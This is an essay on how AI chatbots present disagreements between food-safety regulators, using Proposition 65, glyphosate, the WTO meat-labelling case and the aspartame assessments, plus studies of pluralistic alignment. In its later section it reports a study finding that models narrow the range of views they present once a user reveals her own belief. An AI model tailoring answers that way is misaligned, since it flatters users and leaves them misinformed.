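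In 2018 a California judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when the beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the next year because the evidence didn't suggest that drinking it causes cancer. The standard warning also doesn't show whether a shopper's exposure is just over the threshold or a thousand times over it. A chatbot that attached "some regulators have concerns" to every additive would likewise repeat the warning constantly without indicating the size of the risk.

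California also tried presenting a disagreement directly. It drafted a warning for the weedkiller glyphosate stating that a WHO cancer agency considered the chemical probably carcinogenic, while other authorities, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, considered it unlikely to cause cancer or found the evidence inconclusive. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the state couldn't force companies to print even that version, because its message was too disputed. The ruling concerned free speech, and companies can still let their models mention the dispute. But it shows that a description of a disagreement can be accurate without being neutral.

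Disclosure can also burden one side more than the other. From 2009, American shops had to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico, which sent live animals to American farms and slaughterhouses, complained to the WTO. The case fell under the WTO's treaty on technical regulations, which covers labels unrelated to safety.

In 2012 the Appellate Body accepted that telling shoppers where meat comes from is a legitimate aim, but it ruled against the labels. Meat companies had to track the origin of every animal, and the cheapest way to do that was to buy only American ones. Much of the information never reached shoppers, because restaurants and many processed foods were exempt and some labels could list several countries together. The burden on foreign farmers was therefore out of proportion to what shoppers learned. The United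 States made the labels more detailed and lost again in 2015. After arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate with duties worth about US$1 billion a year, Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork.

A chatbot doesn't make ranchers sort cattle, but it can still be one-sided. For instance, it might volunteer European doubts about American pork without mentioning American doubts about French raw-milk cheese. Each answer might be accurate, but together they would steer people away from one country's food. Developers could check for this by counting how often a model raises foreign objections to each country's products.

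### Aspartame: two WHO bodies on one day

Aspartame is a sweetener that companies have used in diet drinks, chewing gum and yogurt since the 1980s. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) and JECFA, a committee the WHO runs jointly with FAO, published their assessments of it together on 14 July 2023. Their joint announcement, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC, 2023), reports that IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" and that JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

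Two parts of the WHO answered different questions about aspartame, which made it look as though one had called it dangerous and the other safe. According to *Aspartame* (2023), from Ireland's food safety regulator, FSAI, IARC assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA assessed the risk to the public from its use in food. In regulators' terms, IARC looked for a hazard and JECFA estimated a risk.

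IARC's categories rank substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer, not by how potent they are. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, the highest category, though smoking is far more dangerous. IARC put aspartame two steps lower, in Group 2B, based on "limited evidence" in people, meaning that some studies had found a link with liver cancer, but chance or other differences between the people studied could explain it.

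JECFA also considered the cancer evidence and did not find it convincing enough to change the limit. Francesco Branca, then the WHO's director of nutrition and food safety, explained in Nutrition Insight's *Sweet relief?* that the committee identified the hazard and then considered real-life exposure before drawing a conclusion about health. He thought occasional consumption was "most probably not going to be associated with health risk for most individuals".

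Both bodies could be right. The limit allows a 60-kilogram adult 2,400 milligrams of aspartame a day. A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams, so she would reach the limit at 8 to 12 cans if she consumed no other aspartame.

There was also a smaller but real disagreement. The FDA said the studies didn't justify even the word "possibly", and its daily limit is slightly higher, at 50 milligrams per kilogram. Two months earlier, another part of the WHO had advised against using sweeteners to control weight, a separate question that people easily confused with cancer risk.

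Suppose a woman who drinks two cans of diet cola a day asks a model whether aspartame is safe. A poor answer might read:

> Experts disagree about aspartame. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but another WHO expert committee considers it safe. The evidence is mixed, so you may want to limit your intake or talk to a doctor.

Hardly anything in it is false. But it turns two answers to different questions into a dispute and gives each side half a sentence, as if they were evenly matched. It never mentions an amount, so she can't tell whether two cans is a lot. Then it sends her to a doctor, who would probably look up the same announcement. A better answer would be:

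> Two cans a day is well within the amount food safety experts consider safe, which is roughly 8 to 12 cans a day for a 60-kilogram adult, depending on the drink. The World Health Organization's cancer agency calls aspartame "possibly carcinogenic" because some studies have found a link with cancer but couldn't show that aspartame was the cause. That label doesn't estimate your risk from two cans. A separate committee that does assess that risk reviewed the cancer studies and kept the limit unchanged. If you'd rather avoid even an unproven risk, you could switch to water. People with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited condition, should avoid aspartame.

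This version starts with her two cans and gives a number. It mentions the alarming label because she has probably seen it, and explains why the label doesn't contradict the limit. It leaves the choice to her. Its drawback is that it is about three times as long as the poor answer. If she had asked only whether diet cola contains aspartame, "yes" would have been enough.

### Showing the range of reasonable answers

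AI researchers have a more general version of this policy called Overton pluralism. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions a society treats as acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines an Overton-pluralistic model as one that outputs all the reasonable answers to a question, instead of picking one in a way that may be arbitrary or biased. The paper says that deciding where the window ends may be difficult.

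*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores how well models' answers represent different viewpoints. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about values and politics. Participants wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented those views. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

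On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that covered two of them would score about 0.33. A second measure weights each viewpoint by its popularity. If the two viewpoints were that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by about 5%, the answer would score about 0.66 on that measure.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Counting every viewpoint that any of the eight models covered raised the score to only 0.69. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

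But a high score isn't necessarily good for questions about safety. The researchers avoided questions that people could settle by recalling facts. They also cite a definition of a reasonable answer that includes any answer "with which significant swaths of the population would agree". By that definition, a model asked what causes autism would have to include the claim that vaccines do, because many people believe it.

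*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by pairing coverage with validity. Coverage is the share of supported viewpoints that the answer includes. Validity is the share of viewpoints in the answer that have support:

- coverage = supported viewpoints in the answer ÷ all supported viewpoints
- validity = supported viewpoints in the answer ÷ all viewpoints in the answer

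Suppose regulators hold four defensible positions on an additive, and a model lists five positions, including three of those four. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. If it adds a rumour from social media, its coverage stays the same and its validity drops to 3/6. Measuring validity therefore penalises padding, but someone still has to decide which positions are defensible. For food safety, the positions of competent authorities with published reasons are a better starting point than an opinion poll.

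Users might also dislike balanced answers, in which case a company that offered them would lose customers to one that flattered people. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. People rated answers that took their side, answers that took the other side, and answers that gave each side a short paragraph.

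On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of balanced answers was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. That was less than a tenth below the average of about 0.75 for answers that argued for a person's own side. Answers that argued for the other side scored below 0.5. On abortion, though, conservative participants' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other view. Balanced answers also drew more complaints about false balance than the models' ordinary answers did. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

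Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, so their results apply better to how much risk a country should accept than to what a pigment does to DNA. They also measured whether people approved of an answer, and people can approve of an answer that misleads them.

Models may also present fewer views when they know what the user thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real online discussions, and found that the models covered less of that range once a user revealed her own belief. A mother who mentions that she distrusts additives might therefore hear only about EFSA's doubts and not about the later reviews, which she is least likely to have come across.

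None of these studies tested whether people understand a disagreement between regulators better after a chatbot explains it. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing one group the poor answer about aspartame and another the better one, then asking both groups how many cans a day would exceed the limit, whether the two WHO bodies contradict each other, and whether they still trust advice on something undisputed, such as washing vegetables.

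### When a disagreement is worth mentioning

Authorities disagree about so many foods that if a model mentioned every case, its warnings would soon be as easy to ignore as California's Proposition 65 signs. A model should mention a disagreement mainly when knowing about it could reasonably change what the person does.

Knowing that regulators disagree could change what people do about titanium dioxide, since icing is easy to skip, and about alcohol, where British and Canadian limits differ. It probably couldn't change a decision about a single pork chop, where a few words such as "within US limits" are enough to show whose standard the answer uses. For eggs, the right storage advice is enough.

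A disagreement is also worth a sentence if she has probably heard about it, even when it shouldn't change her decision, as with aspartame or the CDC's page on autism. If the model didn't mention it, the model would look ignorant or evasive.

Some people need an answer too urgently for a model to explain how regulators disagree. If a child has just swallowed a handful of tablets, the model should tell the parent to call emergency services or a poison centre, however much regulators differ over the safe dose.

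When there is time, the model can put the main point in the first two sentences and offer to explain the rest. Many users won't take up the offer, so those sentences have to include anything that might change their decision. For example, the model could tell the mother with the birthday cake that the icing is unlikely to harm her child, and that the EU banned the pigment because its experts couldn't rule out damage to DNA.
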